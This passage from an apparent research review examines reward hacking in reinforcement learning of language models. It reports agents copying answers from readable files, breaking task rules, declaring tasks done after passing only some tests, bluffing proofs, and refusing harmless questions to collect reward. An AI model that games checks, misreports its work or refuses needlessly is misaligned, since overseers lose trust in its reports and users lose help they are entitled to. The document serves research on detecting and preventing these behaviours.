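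To test whether the verifier causes the behaviour, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on these tasks for about 500 steps. They rewarded one copy using the simple verifier and the other using the stricter version with renamed trains. The first copy scored similarly on both verifiers until about step 250. Its score on the simple verifier then kept rising while its score on the stricter one levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. For the second copy, the gap stayed near zero throughout.

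This is good evidence that the flaw in the verifier caused the shortcuts. But the two runs used different verifiers on tasks of the same difficulty, and the reported rewards cover all the tasks together, so the experiment does not show whether the shortcuts began on the complex tasks or whether training only on simple tasks would have prevented them.

### Changing the difficulty of the task

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that the model learned to reward hack in every unmonitored training run on a hard set of coding problems, compared with 60% of runs on an easier set.

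Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) kept the exploit fixed and varied how easily the model could earn the legitimate part of its reward. A 1-billion-parameter model wrote short texts that had to meet up to nine requirements, such as avoiding commas or writing exactly five sentences. The reward combined a score for these requirements with a hidden bonus for using the word "silver", which the prompt never asked for. The table gives the number of training steps before half of the responses earned the bonus.

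| Rule for the task score | Task score during training | Steps until half earned the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Must pass every check | Stayed near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest check counts | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Must pass any one check | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average of all checks | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average of seven checks | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The bonus spread fastest when the task score was unattainable, but almost as fast when the score was already perfect. This fits the theory for graded rewards, where a prompt is vulnerable when its responses vary little in quality, whether they are all bad or all good. Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards would strengthen this pattern, because the bonus is almost the only source of variation when task scores barely vary.

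The fastest case was also probably not one of low attainable quality. With nine checks, an average score of 0.95 means a response fails 0.45 checks on average, so at least 55% of responses must pass all nine. The model could therefore learn to meet every requirement when it received partial credit. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the reward was too sparse for it to learn this, because it hardly ever passed all nine checks.

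Prime Intellect also tried a requirement that lowers the ceiling more directly, forbidding any word that contains the letter "v". This rules out many ordinary words as well as the bonus word, "silver". Prime Intellect reports that the requirement made hacking easier, even though using the bonus word now broke a rule. The task score levelled off, leaving the bonus as the only part of the reward that the model could still increase. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to lowering the ceiling while keeping partial credit, but Prime Intellect gives no step count for it and reports no repeats for any condition.

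Other experiments vary the difficulty of the exploit. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) added hints to mathematics problems that gave away the answer, and in some runs disguised the hint as a calculation, such as 3×3+3 instead of 12. A 7-billion-parameter model took longer to learn to use the hint as the calculation grew longer. The difficulty of honest work therefore matters relative to the difficulty of the exploit, and an experiment that makes tasks harder can miss the effect if it also makes cheating harder.

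*Countdown-Code* (2026) trained models on number puzzles with a hackable test and then measured how often they cheated on ordinary programming problems. For one model specialized in coding, the rate rose from 4% before training to 41% afterwards. Rates were lower on a second, harder set of programming problems, the reverse of what the hypothesis predicts. However, the models did not train on either set, and the two may differ in how easy they are to cheat on, which may explain the result.

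### Flawed reasoning behind correct answers

Exploitation can be hard to see when the verifier checks only the final answer. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) examined the reasoning in responses that reached the right answer, using 100 problems from each of several groups. The reasoning was worse on problems the model had rarely solved before training. Of these, the problems the model went on to learn showed better reasoning early in training, while the reasoning behind many correct answers stayed poor on the problems it failed to learn.

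These results are consistent with the first part of the hypothesis, but they describe the hack share, which can be high on hard problems simply because sound solutions are rare.

### Changing the order of tasks

A developer can also keep the same tasks and change when the model sees them. This avoids one problem with comparing easy and hard datasets, which is that their tasks differ in many ways besides difficulty.

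Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, collected 325 training runs on programming problems, using models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. They recorded the step at which at least half of a model's responses were hacks. Training commonly starts with the problems that the model solves most often, and models trained in this order reached that point earlier than with many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems until late in training, when few correct responses compete with the hacks.

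Deng and colleagues then fitted a small simulator to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to screen new training orders for the larger one. The simulator tracks the chance of a correct response, a hack or an ordinary failure on each problem, and estimates how reinforcing a response to one problem affects responses to the others. In real training, four orders designed by hand and chosen with the simulator delayed the hacks' takeover by an average of 96.6% relative to four standard orders. Correct, honest responses were also slightly more common before the takeover. Because the researchers measured a delay, their result does not show that any order prevents hacking in a longer run.

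Mixing in easy problems might help because an exploit has a smaller advantage on problems with a high pass rate. Easy problems where the exploit fails may also make it rarer on other problems, through the mechanism that Li and colleagues found in their multiplication simulation. An easy-first order provides these benefits early, when hacks are still rare, but no longer provides them when training reaches the hard problems.

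### Removing tasks that the model never solves

Many developers drop hard tasks before training, mainly to save computation and avoid faulty data. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) describes a filter that gives a weak and a strong model 16 attempts each at every problem. It removes problems that the weak model almost always solves, and problems that the strong model never solves, which may be faulty. It also removes problems on which the weak model does better than the strong one. Many of these had wrong answer keys, which the weak model had probably memorized.

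The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering the training problems repeatedly as the model improved. It attributes most training stalls to problems that were too easy, problems that were effectively impossible within the allowed number of attempts, or flaws that made a shortcut easier than real reasoning. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a filter that removes yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, as well as questions whose answers are unusually common in the dataset, such as 0 or 1. According to the report, such questions can teach a model to guess instead of working out the answer.

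None of these filters comes with a comparison of hacking rates with and without it. A filter based on pass rates can also keep an impossible task if the model used for filtering passes it by cheating.

*Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (Yao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) compares training with and without a task filter for agents that work by typing commands into a computer. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to check the instructions, files and verifier for each of about 14,400 artificial tasks, and it classified only 36% as free of defects. The most common defect, in 40% of tasks, was a verifier that would accept unfinished work. They then had GPT-5.4 attempt each defect-free task twice and dropped the ones it never solved, which left about 3,500.

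They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on these filtered tasks and compared it with one trained on 3,500 tasks drawn at random from the full collection. The average score on four benchmarks was 12.5 before reinforcement learning, 17.7 after training on the random tasks and 19.4 after training on the filtered ones. The model trained on random tasks scored slightly higher on one of the four benchmarks.

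The filter may not explain all of the improvement, because the better-scoring recipe also penalized repeated commands. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of task difficulty from that of verifier quality, since the filter removed both unsolved tasks and badly tested ones. Yao and colleagues did not measure how often either model hacked. The filter also missed some defects. A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, agreed with GPT-5.4 on 94 of the 105 tasks GPT-5.4 marked defective but on only 6 of the 15 it marked sound.

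Some responses from the unfiltered tasks do follow the sequence that the hypothesis describes, in which honest work falls short and an exploit replaces it. In one, an agent had to reconstruct the text of a news ticker from a video. Its honest attempt scored 0.37 for similarity to the correct text, below the pass mark of 0.85. The agent then copied the correct text from a file that the task's designers had left readable, and received the full reward. In another, the agent had to compute a result with a C++ program. The program kept timing out, so the agent produced the answer with a separate Python program, which the instructions forbade. The verifier checked only that a C++ program existed and that the answer was right. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

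### Making the model more capable before training

In a different experiment, Yao and colleagues kept the tasks and verifiers fixed and varied the model's starting ability. They used a collection in which GPT-5.4 judged only 10% of tasks to be sound. Some runs gave partial credit for passing some of the tests. Before reinforcement learning, they trained one version of the model on 13,600 examples of command-line work covering a narrow range of skills, and another on 78,000 examples covering a wider range.

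The narrowly prepared model's training reward and its score on similar tasks rose, but its performance on other benchmarks fell and its responses grew shorter. Yao and colleagues concluded from these changes, and from reading the responses, that the model had learned to pass some of the tests and then declare the task finished. The broadly prepared model improved on the other benchmarks with both partial credit and all-or-nothing rewards. Yao and colleagues suggest that it needed shortcuts less because it could do the tasks.

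This evidence is useful because the improvement came from greater ability, not better tests. But it does not isolate the effect of the ceiling. The broader preparation also used almost six times as many examples and may have made the model less likely to stop early to begin with. It also raised the rate of honest success at the start of training, so sparse reward could explain the difference too.

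### Keeping the prompts with low scores

In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that hacking of learned judges was more frequent and more severe on prompts with higher scores. They had added 5 million new prompts to an existing set of 1 million, but test results did not improve, and they declined after about 3,500 steps. For most kinds of prompt, a judge model scored each response against a reference answer, with 0.5 meaning that the two were equally good. About 90% of the new prompts received scores above 0.5, but when the researchers read the responses, they found that many high-scoring ones were worse than the references.

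The next experiment added only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores, adjusted for subject, to the original prompts. Performance kept improving between steps 2,000 and 4,000, while it levelled off with the original prompts alone. On a model with about 150 billion parameters, the selection raised the overall test score from 34.0 to 35.1. Adding 20% or 50% of the new prompts gave worse results than adding 10%.

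Shen and colleagues selected prompts with low scores, which they describe as harder to learn and less prone to hacking. Successful hacking raises a prompt's score, so this selection removes hacked prompts whatever their difficulty. The result seems to contradict the hypothesis, but it is better evidence against using a proxy score to measure difficulty than for hard prompts being safe.

They also changed the order of training, starting with coding, then adding mathematics, and later the prompts that relied on less reliable judges. This orders tasks by verifier strength rather than difficulty. On the larger model, the ordering added only 0.3 points to the gain from prompt selection.

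### Separating a low ceiling from sparse reward

Making training data harder usually both lowers the quality the model can attain and leaves fewer correct responses to reinforce. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts but could learn to solve it 90% of the time. Only about 1.6% of groups of 16 responses contain a correct one, while an exploit that occurs once in 100 responses appears in about 15% of groups. The update depends only on the responses in the group, so early training on this problem is almost the same as training on an impossible one, even though the attainable quality is high.

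A clean experiment would therefore vary the ceiling and the starting success rate separately. The table describes four kinds of prompt, each with an exploit that always passes and initially makes up 1% of responses. The predictions come from the simplified equation used earlier, which gives each type of response its own logit and omits the KL penalty and the division by the standard deviation. One unit of time is how long the model takes to reach a 95% pass rate on the first kind of prompt.

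| Kind of prompt | Honest success at the start | Ceiling | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learnable, often solved | 30% | Near 100% | Honest work crowds out the exploit |
| Limited by luck | 30% | 30% | Exploit reaches half of responses after more than 5 units |
| Learnable, rarely solved | 0.1% | Near 100% | Exploit reaches half after about 4 units |
| Impossible | 0% | 0% | Exploit reaches half after about 4 units |

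Comparing the two kinds of prompt that start at 30% would isolate the effect of the ceiling. Researchers could create the luck-limited kind by making the correct answer depend on a hidden random draw, repeated for each response, so that any honest guess is right 30% of the time. The model would then often be rewarded for honest work but could not raise its honest success rate. If exploits spread on these prompts but not on the learnable ones, the ceiling has an effect separate from that of the starting success rate. The runs would have to be long, because after one unit of time the exploit would have grown only from 1% to about 1.2% of responses on the luck-limited prompts. Researchers who ran a short experiment would wrongly conclude that the ceiling has no effect.

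Comparing the two kinds of learnable prompt would isolate the effect of sparse reward. Researchers could take problems that the model rarely solves and train it on worked solutions until it solves 30% of them, without changing the verifier. They would also need to check that this training leaves the exploit rate at 1%, which the experiment with broader preparation did not do. If exploitation then disappears, the lack of early successes caused it, and a developer could fix it with demonstrations or easier practice problems. Neither would help on impossible or luck-limited prompts, for which the developer would have to repair the verifier, change the target or drop the prompt.

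Researchers first need to train a separate model on each of the four kinds of prompt, because exploits learned on one prompt can spread to others through shared parameters. A later run could mix all four. Researchers would also need several runs per condition, since Deng and colleagues found that when hacking takes over varies widely between repeats of the same recipe.

The experiments would also need a reliable measure of the share of responses that are exploits. A stricter verifier that isn't used to compute the reward, like the one with renamed trains, can provide it, but disagreement between two verifiers is not always exploitation. Zhang audited all 2,821 responses in the main experiment that earned a reward from the original tests but failed the larger set, and confirmed that only about 48% were actually wrong.

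## Fine-tuning on questions that have no answer

A mathematics problem that omits a necessary fact has no correct answer, so a good response is to say that it can't be solved as written. A verifier that compares final answers with an answer key gives that response a reward of 0. Developers can change this by setting the reward for an honest "I don't know", which makes unanswerable questions a fairly direct test of whether training can account for low attainable quality.

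### How standard training removes refusals

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) used OpenAI's o3-mini to make unanswerable versions of problems from DeepScaleR, a collection of 40,307 competition problems. The model altered problems in one of five ways: deleting a key fact, making a fact vague, adding an unrealistic condition, asking about something the problem never mentions, or removing the question. In one original, someone writes consecutive integers starting with 1 on a blackboard and erases one, and the solver must find the erased number from the average of the rest. Without "starting with 1", many answers fit. Two of the researchers checked a sample and judged 87% of the changes successful, so about one in eight of the altered problems may have been faulty or still solvable.

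They trained four models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, for 200 steps of PPO. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. The standard runs used only ordinary problems and rewarded only correct answers. After these runs, every model refused less often on three sets of unanswerable questions. On UMWP, a set of mathematics word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the unanswerable questions before training and 8% afterwards.

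Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain such behaviour by comparing models to students who guess in exams. Under binary grading, a correct answer scores 1 and everything else, including "I don't know", scores 0, so a model that is unsure can only score by guessing. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined give no credit for abstaining. On these benchmarks, a model that abstains when unsure ranks below an otherwise identical model that always guesses. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers who optimize for these rankings therefore encourage guessing, but they do not test this argument about incentives with training runs.

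Their proof assumes that some response would score 1. On a question with no answer, a guess and a refusal both score 0, so binary grading favours neither. The standard runs also contained no deliberately unanswerable problems. Refusals were most likely lost because refusing an answerable problem scored lower than solving it, and the resulting updates made refusal rarer on all questions, including unanswerable ones. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) likewise argues that models trained on answerable mathematics get into the habit of producing a number and keep doing so on questions they should decline.

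Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, found a similar loss on NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions. Binary rewards drove abstention to zero in two models, but the effect on errors differed. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had abstained on 32.5% of questions, and its wrong answers rose from 44.5% to 63.0%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had abstained on only 6% and learned to answer many more questions correctly, so its wrong answers fell from 55.3% to 43.7%. When a question has no answer, the model cannot learn to answer it correctly, so every lost refusal becomes an error.

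### Adding unanswerable problems to the training set

Shi and colleagues then replaced some of the training problems with unanswerable versions, on which only "I don't know" earned a reward of 1. The table compares standard training with training in which 10% of the problems were unanswerable. The last column is an average over five sets of answerable mathematics problems.

| Model | Refusals on UMWP | Refusals on SelfAware (factual) | Refusals on new altered problems | Average accuracy |
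|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% | 52.8% → 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% | 53.4% → 49.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% | 33.8% → 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 0% → 1% | 49.4% → 47.2% |

Most of the losses on individual tests were 5 percentage points or less. The largest was 10 points, on a set of only 40 problems.

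The models' refusals transferred to factual questions even though all the training problems were mathematical. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models learned to reason about their own uncertainty. But the SelfAware questions they used were all unanswerable, such as where all aliens live, and they included no answerable factual questions. The 99% refusal rate could therefore also mean that the model had started refusing factual questions in general.

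The experiments replaced 0%, 1%, 10%, 30% or 50% of the training problems with unanswerable ones. Replacing 1% made little difference. Qwen2.5-7B refused about 80% of unanswerable questions when 10% of the problems were replaced, and about 95% when 30% or 50% were. The smallest model did not reach a 90% refusal rate until 30% were replaced. With half the problems replaced, accuracy on answerable problems was about 45% for Qwen2.5-7B, down from 55% with none replaced, and about 25% for Llama, down from 36%. Part of this loss may have come from training on half as many answerable problems.

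A high proportion of unanswerable problems is risky because it can make refusing everything the better strategy. Suppose a model solves half of the answerable problems but cannot tell which problems are answerable. If 10% are unanswerable, refusing everything earns an average reward of 0.10 and answering everything earns 0.45. If 50% are unanswerable, refusing everything earns 0.50 and answering everything earns 0.25. The two strategies break even when a third of the problems are unanswerable. Below that point, refusing increases the model's reward only if it learns to recognize unanswerable problems.

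### A reward for abstaining on any question

Training on altered problems requires labels marking which problems have no answer, but a fixed reward for abstaining does not. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and abstaining earns *a*. A model with probability *p* of being right earns *p* on average by answering, so it should abstain when *p* is below *a*. If *a* = 0.3, abstaining earns 0.2 more than answering does on average when *p* = 0.1, and 0.3 less when *p* = 0.6. On an unanswerable question *p* is 0, so abstaining is better for any positive *a*.

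The same scoring rule therefore leads to different behaviour on questions with different ceilings. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) gives abstaining a fixed reward of this kind and lets the model stop partway through its reasoning.

Penalizing errors has the same effect. Subtracting a from all three rewards and dividing by 1 − a gives 1 for a correct answer, −a/(1 − a) for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The threshold is still a. This is Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow published in 1970. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in each test question. If the instructions ask for more than 90% confidence, for example, a wrong answer loses 9 points.

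The rule compares a, the reward for abstaining, with the chance that the verifier accepts an answer, which may exceed p, the chance that the answer is right. If the verifier accepts a fraction f of wrong answers, answering earns p + (1 − p)f on average. With a = 0.3 and f = 0.2, the model earns more by answering whenever p exceeds 0.125. Once f reaches 0.3, abstaining never earns more. A modest reward for abstaining can deter guesses that are unlikely to pass, but not an exploit that passes every time, such as deleting a contradictory test.

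### What models learn from abstention rewards

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, varied the reward for abstaining on multiple-choice medical questions. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so if abstaining earns r, answering has the higher expected reward only when the probability of being correct is above (1 + r)/2. They tested on only about 100 questions.

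| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Granite, 2B: correct, wrong, abstained | Qwen, 4B: correct, wrong, abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49%, 51%, 0% | 61%, 39%, 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46%, 46%, 7% | 60%, 33%, 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15%, 6%, 78% | 56%, 27%, 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0%, 0%, 100% | 48%, 10%, 41% |

Each question had four possible answers, so a random guess was right 25% of the time. The lowest reward gave the models no reason to abstain, and neither model abstained. Qwen became more selective as the reward rose. It was right on 61% of the questions it answered at the lowest setting and 82% at the highest.

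Granite abstained on every question at the highest setting, where abstaining earned 0.3, and this was probably a mistake even under the scoring rule. When abstaining earned 0, it answered 21% of the questions and got 71% of those right. At that accuracy, answering the same questions at the highest setting would have earned about 0.43 each on average, more than abstaining.

Gao, Huang and colleagues describe how this "abstention trap" develops in group-based training. Early on, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Any reward above that of a wrong answer gives abstaining a positive advantage in these groups. With rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct came to abstain on 83% of the factual questions, and its correct answers fell from 23% to 12%. In an extreme case, a model abstained on every question, so its groups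 produced no more updates.

Their alternative rewards abstaining only when no response in the group is correct. They also apply binary rewards to half of the data in an initial stage, so that the model learns to answer more questions. With this method, the same Qwen model answered 26% of questions correctly and abstained on 49.5%. However, the test for whether the model can answer a question depends on chance. If every response attempts an answer with a 10% chance of being correct, a group of eight contains a correct answer 57% of the time, and abstaining then earns a penalty.

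The opposite problem arises when a model never abstains, because training then has no abstentions to reinforce. When Gao, Huang and colleagues used only binary rewards in the first stage, abstention disappeared and did not return in the second. Jha and colleagues saw something similar on open-ended mathematics problems, where Granite almost never abstained at the start. Reinforcement learning alone left abstention at zero, but it reached 39% after supervised training with "I don't know" as the target for a random 30% of questions.

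### Why the threshold rule and training can disagree

Chow's rule gives the best decision for each question separately, but training updates parameters that all questions share. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that this sharing can make a model refuse questions it could answer. When answering every training question would lose points on average, hard questions can push the model toward refusing easy ones too. The paper proves that separate parameters for each question would prevent this.

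A KL penalty toward the starting model may not prevent this. If the model answers with probability s, the gradients of the reward and the penalty both contain the factor s(1 − s), so both vanish as s approaches zero. The average reward rises from a negative value toward zero, so the reward curve appears to show improvement.

Che and colleagues tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a mixture of easy and hard factual questions. They tracked 500 held-out questions that the model answered reliably. Within ten updates, its median probability of answering them fell from essentially 1 to at most 0.008. When forced to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. In a control that removed the reward updates from only the hard questions, the median stayed at 1 in all three pairs of runs, so the hard questions caused the collapse on the easy ones. A 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed,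 and it recovered only after more than 6,000 updates.

GRPO can also change the confidence threshold for answering. Suppose a wrong answer loses 4.5 points, so the model should answer only when it is at least 82% confident. If one response in a group of 16 is an answer and the rest are abstentions, dividing by the standard deviation gives that answer an advantage of +3.87 if it is right and −3.87 if it is wrong. The size of the penalty cancels out, so when answers are this rare, training favours answering whenever the model is more than 50% likely to be right. Che and colleagues point out that the shift makes no difference at a penalty of 1, where the intended threshold is already 50%. They give this as one reason why methods such as *TIAR* (2026) can reduce guessing without runaway refusal.

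Their own solution requires the model to answer every question and report its confidence. Developers apply the threshold only when people use the model. One version of the score is 1 minus the squared difference between the reported confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. On its own, this score rewards deliberate errors on hard questions. A model that is right 30% of the time and honestly reports 0.3 scores 0.79 on average, but it can score 1 by answering wrongly on purpose and reporting 0. Adding 2 points for a correct answer removes this incentive, because the honest model then averages 1.39, while a deliberate error still scores 1. With this combined score, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%.

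### Bluffing when an honest answer may fail

Saying that something is impossible can take work. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) gave a 3-billion-parameter model sets of facts and logical rules and asked whether a certain conclusion followed. When it did not, an honest response had to say so and list everything that did follow. This response earned a reward of r if a checker accepted the list. The model could also bluff by claiming, without a valid proof, that the conclusion followed, which always earned a reward of b.

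If honest attempts succeed with probability p, they earn more than bluffing when p·r exceeds b. No run that started above this threshold ended with the model mostly bluffing. Bottman and Oblomkov raised p from 0.66 to 0.77 by first training the model with rewards only for valid proofs and lists. When the improved and original models were then trained with the same rewards, all three runs of the improved model stayed mostly honest, while none of the three runs of the original model did. So exploitation decreased when honest success became more likely and the target stayed fixed, although the earlier training had also made the model better at recognizing when the conclusion did follow.

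Another comparison comes close to separating the effect of the ceiling from that of the starting success rate. In a "lottery" version, an honest verdict earned r at random, with probability equal to the model's initial success rate, whether or not its list was valid. Honest work therefore earned the same average reward at the start, but the model could not raise that reward by improving, as on the luck-limited prompts described earlier. In nine matched pairs of runs that started below the threshold, all nine lottery runs collapsed into bluffing, while five of the nine runs with the real checker ended mostly honest.

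Room for improvement protected honesty only close to the threshold. When honest attempts initially earned 95% as much reward as bluffing, the model improved enough for them to earn more than bluffing in all four runs with the checker. At 80%, bluffing took over, and honest attempts became too rare to reinforce before the model could improve enough.

### Refusal as an exploit

A larger reward for honest verdicts is not always better. In a second task, Bottman and Oblomkov's models judged whether programs were correct, and a bug report earned a reward if the model gave an input that made the program fail. When the reward for honest bug reports started at three times the reward for bluffing, two models came to accept only 45% and 52% of the correct programs, down from 80% and 74% before reinforcement learning.

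*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with refusals. The researchers trained models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse dangerous ones. Their simplest reward detected refusal phrases and assigned the following scores, with small adjustments for length and repetition.

| Type of question | Refuse | Answer |
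|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 |

In the training set without ambiguous questions, refusing is the better choice whenever the chance of danger exceeds one third. Dangerous questions made up 36% of that set, so even a model that ignored the images would have scored slightly better by refusing everything (+0.12 on average) than by answering everything (−0.12). In the set with ambiguous questions, refusing everything would have averaged +0.72 and answering everything about 0.

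A larger model judged whether each response was reward hacking, a category that included needless refusals and generic answers. For the 2-billion-parameter model, the rate was 42.6% without ambiguous questions and 48.1% with them. A second reward made refusal the worse choice on ambiguous questions and added points for words that matched a reference answer. With this reward, the rates fell to 25.5% and 30.6%, respectively. The 32-billion-parameter model had lower rates under both rewards, but its rate was still 11.9% with the second reward and no ambiguous questions.

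These results show that refusal can become an exploit, but not that low attainable quality causes it. Good answers to the harmless questions existed, and the reference answers to the ambiguous ones were helpful replies with a short safety note. The fault was in the rewards, which overvalued a stock refusal. The second reward changed several things at once, so the improvement cannot be attributed solely to the lower reward for refusing.

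Developers can discourage empty refusals by requiring more than a stock phrase. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model for abstaining on unanswerable questions and for correctly identifying the missing information. The model abstained more appropriately and still performed well on answerable questions. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a reward for ending the reasoning once the model detects missing information. This reward also reduced guessing. A refusal that names a missing fact is harder to reuse on every question, but rewarding it requires a scorer that can check the explanation.

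### Whether a confident guess is an exploit

Kalai and colleagues present guessing as the best response to binary grading. Guessing could still be an exploit, because deleting a contradictory test is also the best response to a scorer that rewards it. To judge whether a behavior is an exploit, it is more useful to compare the proxy reward with what the designers want.

Suppose the designers value an honest abstention at 0.3 but the scorer gives it 0. On a question the model has a 10% chance of getting right, guessing instead of abstaining raises the expected proxy reward from 0 to 0.1 but lowers the expected true quality from 0.3 to 0.1. Habitual guessing is then an exploit, even though the verifier judges every answer correctly. If wrong answers do no harm, as when someone checks every proposed solution before using it, the designers may place no value on an abstention, in which case guessing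 is a legitimate attempt.

In the study by Shi and colleagues, standard training did the most harm on questions with no accepted answer, where attainable accuracy was zero. Guessing on these questions earns no reward, so it is neither an exploit nor a rational response to the score, and higher reward for guessing cannot explain the harm. This weakens the study as evidence for the hypothesis.

Bluffing in Bottman and Oblomkov's logic task is a clearer exploit, because it always earned a reward and was always wrong. They also tested whether the models had lost the ability to tell when a conclusion followed. Before reinforcement learning, they fitted a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity, to separate problems whose conclusion followed from problems whose conclusion did not. In ten models that had collapsed into bluffing, the probe still ranked a problem of the first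 kind above one of the second 92–99% of the time. Its scores had shifted, so the original cutoff misclassified most of the problems on which the models bluffed, but the models' internal activity still contained the information needed to distinguish the two kinds.

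## Experiments that give each prompt its own reward target

If a uniform target causes exploitation, a target fitted to each prompt should reduce it. Several groups have trained language models with such targets, usually against learned reward models. The most common method is to score a reference response to the same prompt and shape the reward so that scoring far above the reference adds little reward.

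### A reward that flattens above a reference

In 2024, Wang and colleagues derived a reward of this kind from a simple goal. They wanted the trained model to respond as the starting model would if it gave only good responses. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a response y to prompt x should then be proportional to

π₀(y|x) · P(good | x, y).

By the optimal-policy formula, training on a reward u gives a policy proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(u(x, y)/β). The two expressions agree when β = 1 and u(x, y) = log P(good | x, y). A smaller β raises that probability to a higher power, which favours good responses more strongly.

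Wang and colleagues call a response good if people would prefer it to a reference response. In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of that preference is σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)), where r_ref(x) is the reference's score. The reward is therefore

u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)).

The subtraction also removes the arbitrary constant that a reward model may add to every score on a prompt. The slope of this function is 1 − σ(r − r_ref). Three points below the reference, a small increase in the score earns about 95% as much as it would under the raw reward. The figure falls to 50% at the reference and about 5% three points above it.

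Wang and colleagues compare a response that beats the reference 99% of the time with one that beats it 99.9% of the time. Their raw scores differ by 2.3 points. At β = 1, training on raw rewards multiplies the odds of the better response relative to the other by e^2.3, or about 10. After the transformation, the factor is 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. A reward model probably can't tell these responses apart reliably, so most of the tenfold shift would reflect its errors. At β = 0.1, the factor would be about ten billion with raw rewards and 1.09 with transformed ones.

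The transformation limits the incentive to exploit but does not remove it. No matter how high an exploit scores, its transformed reward is at most log 2 (about 0.69) higher than that of a response at the reference. At the optimum, its odds relative to that response therefore grow by a factor of at most 2^(1/β), which is 2 at β = 1 and 1,024 at β = 0.1.

For a model trained to be helpful, Wang and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each prompt from the starting model and set the reference at the estimated 85th percentile of their scores. In the earlier example with normally distributed quality and error, this reference is 1.16 points above the average on the easy prompt and 0.58 on the hard one. A response that just reaches the reference contains about 0.23 points of error on the easy prompt and 0.46 on the hard one, compared with 0.4 and 1.6 when the target was 2 points above each prompt's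 average. The fitted reference therefore cuts the error on the hard prompt by more than two thirds, but error still makes up the same share of the score above average.

The experiments trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 using a reward model with 220 million parameters and a range of KL penalties. Two larger models, used as judges, both rated the results of the transformed reward higher at every KL distance from the starting model, so the improvement did not come simply from changing the model less. There were also fewer very high and very low scores.

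Wang and colleagues then counted two known shortcuts. With raw rewards, models trained for helpfulness tended to format answers as lists, and models trained for harmlessness often told people to consult a doctor, lawyer or other professional. Both were much less common with the transformed reward. A list or a referral can be the right answer, so these counts measure exploitation only roughly.

### Separating the subtraction from the saturation

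The transformation subtracts a reference and then flattens the result with a log-sigmoid. Wang and colleagues also tested each step alone on the helpfulness task and found that only the combination helped. Subtracting the reference alone made no difference. Applying the log-sigmoid to raw scores, which amounts to using a reference of 0 for every prompt, gave worse results than the raw reward.

A small example shows why this might happen. The best honest responses score 7 on an easy prompt and 2 on a hard one, and the references are 6 and 1. The table compares the reward for an honest improvement on the easy prompt with the reward for an exploit on the hard one.

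| Reward | Honest improvement on the easy prompt, from 5 to 7 | Exploit on the hard prompt, from 2 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | +2 | +3 |
| Score minus reference | +2 | +3 |
| Log-sigmoid, reference 0 for both | +0.006 | +0.12 |
| Log-sigmoid, each prompt's own reference | +1.0 | +0.30 |

With a shared reference of 0, honest work on the easy prompt earns almost no reward, and the exploit earns about twenty times as much. With separate references, honest work earns more than three times as much as the exploit.

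This ablation is the most direct test of the second part of the hypothesis, because it compares a common saturation point with a fitted one while keeping the same curve. But the common point, zero, is arbitrary, and the best single constant might have done better. Separate references also correct for the reward model's arbitrary constants, which would help even if every prompt had the same ceiling. To separate these effects, researchers could subtract each prompt's average score, then compare saturation at a common height above that average with saturation at a height fitted to each prompt. A third run could shuffle the fitted heights among prompts. If shuffling did no harm, the benefit would not come from matching the target to the prompt.

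### Preference as Reward

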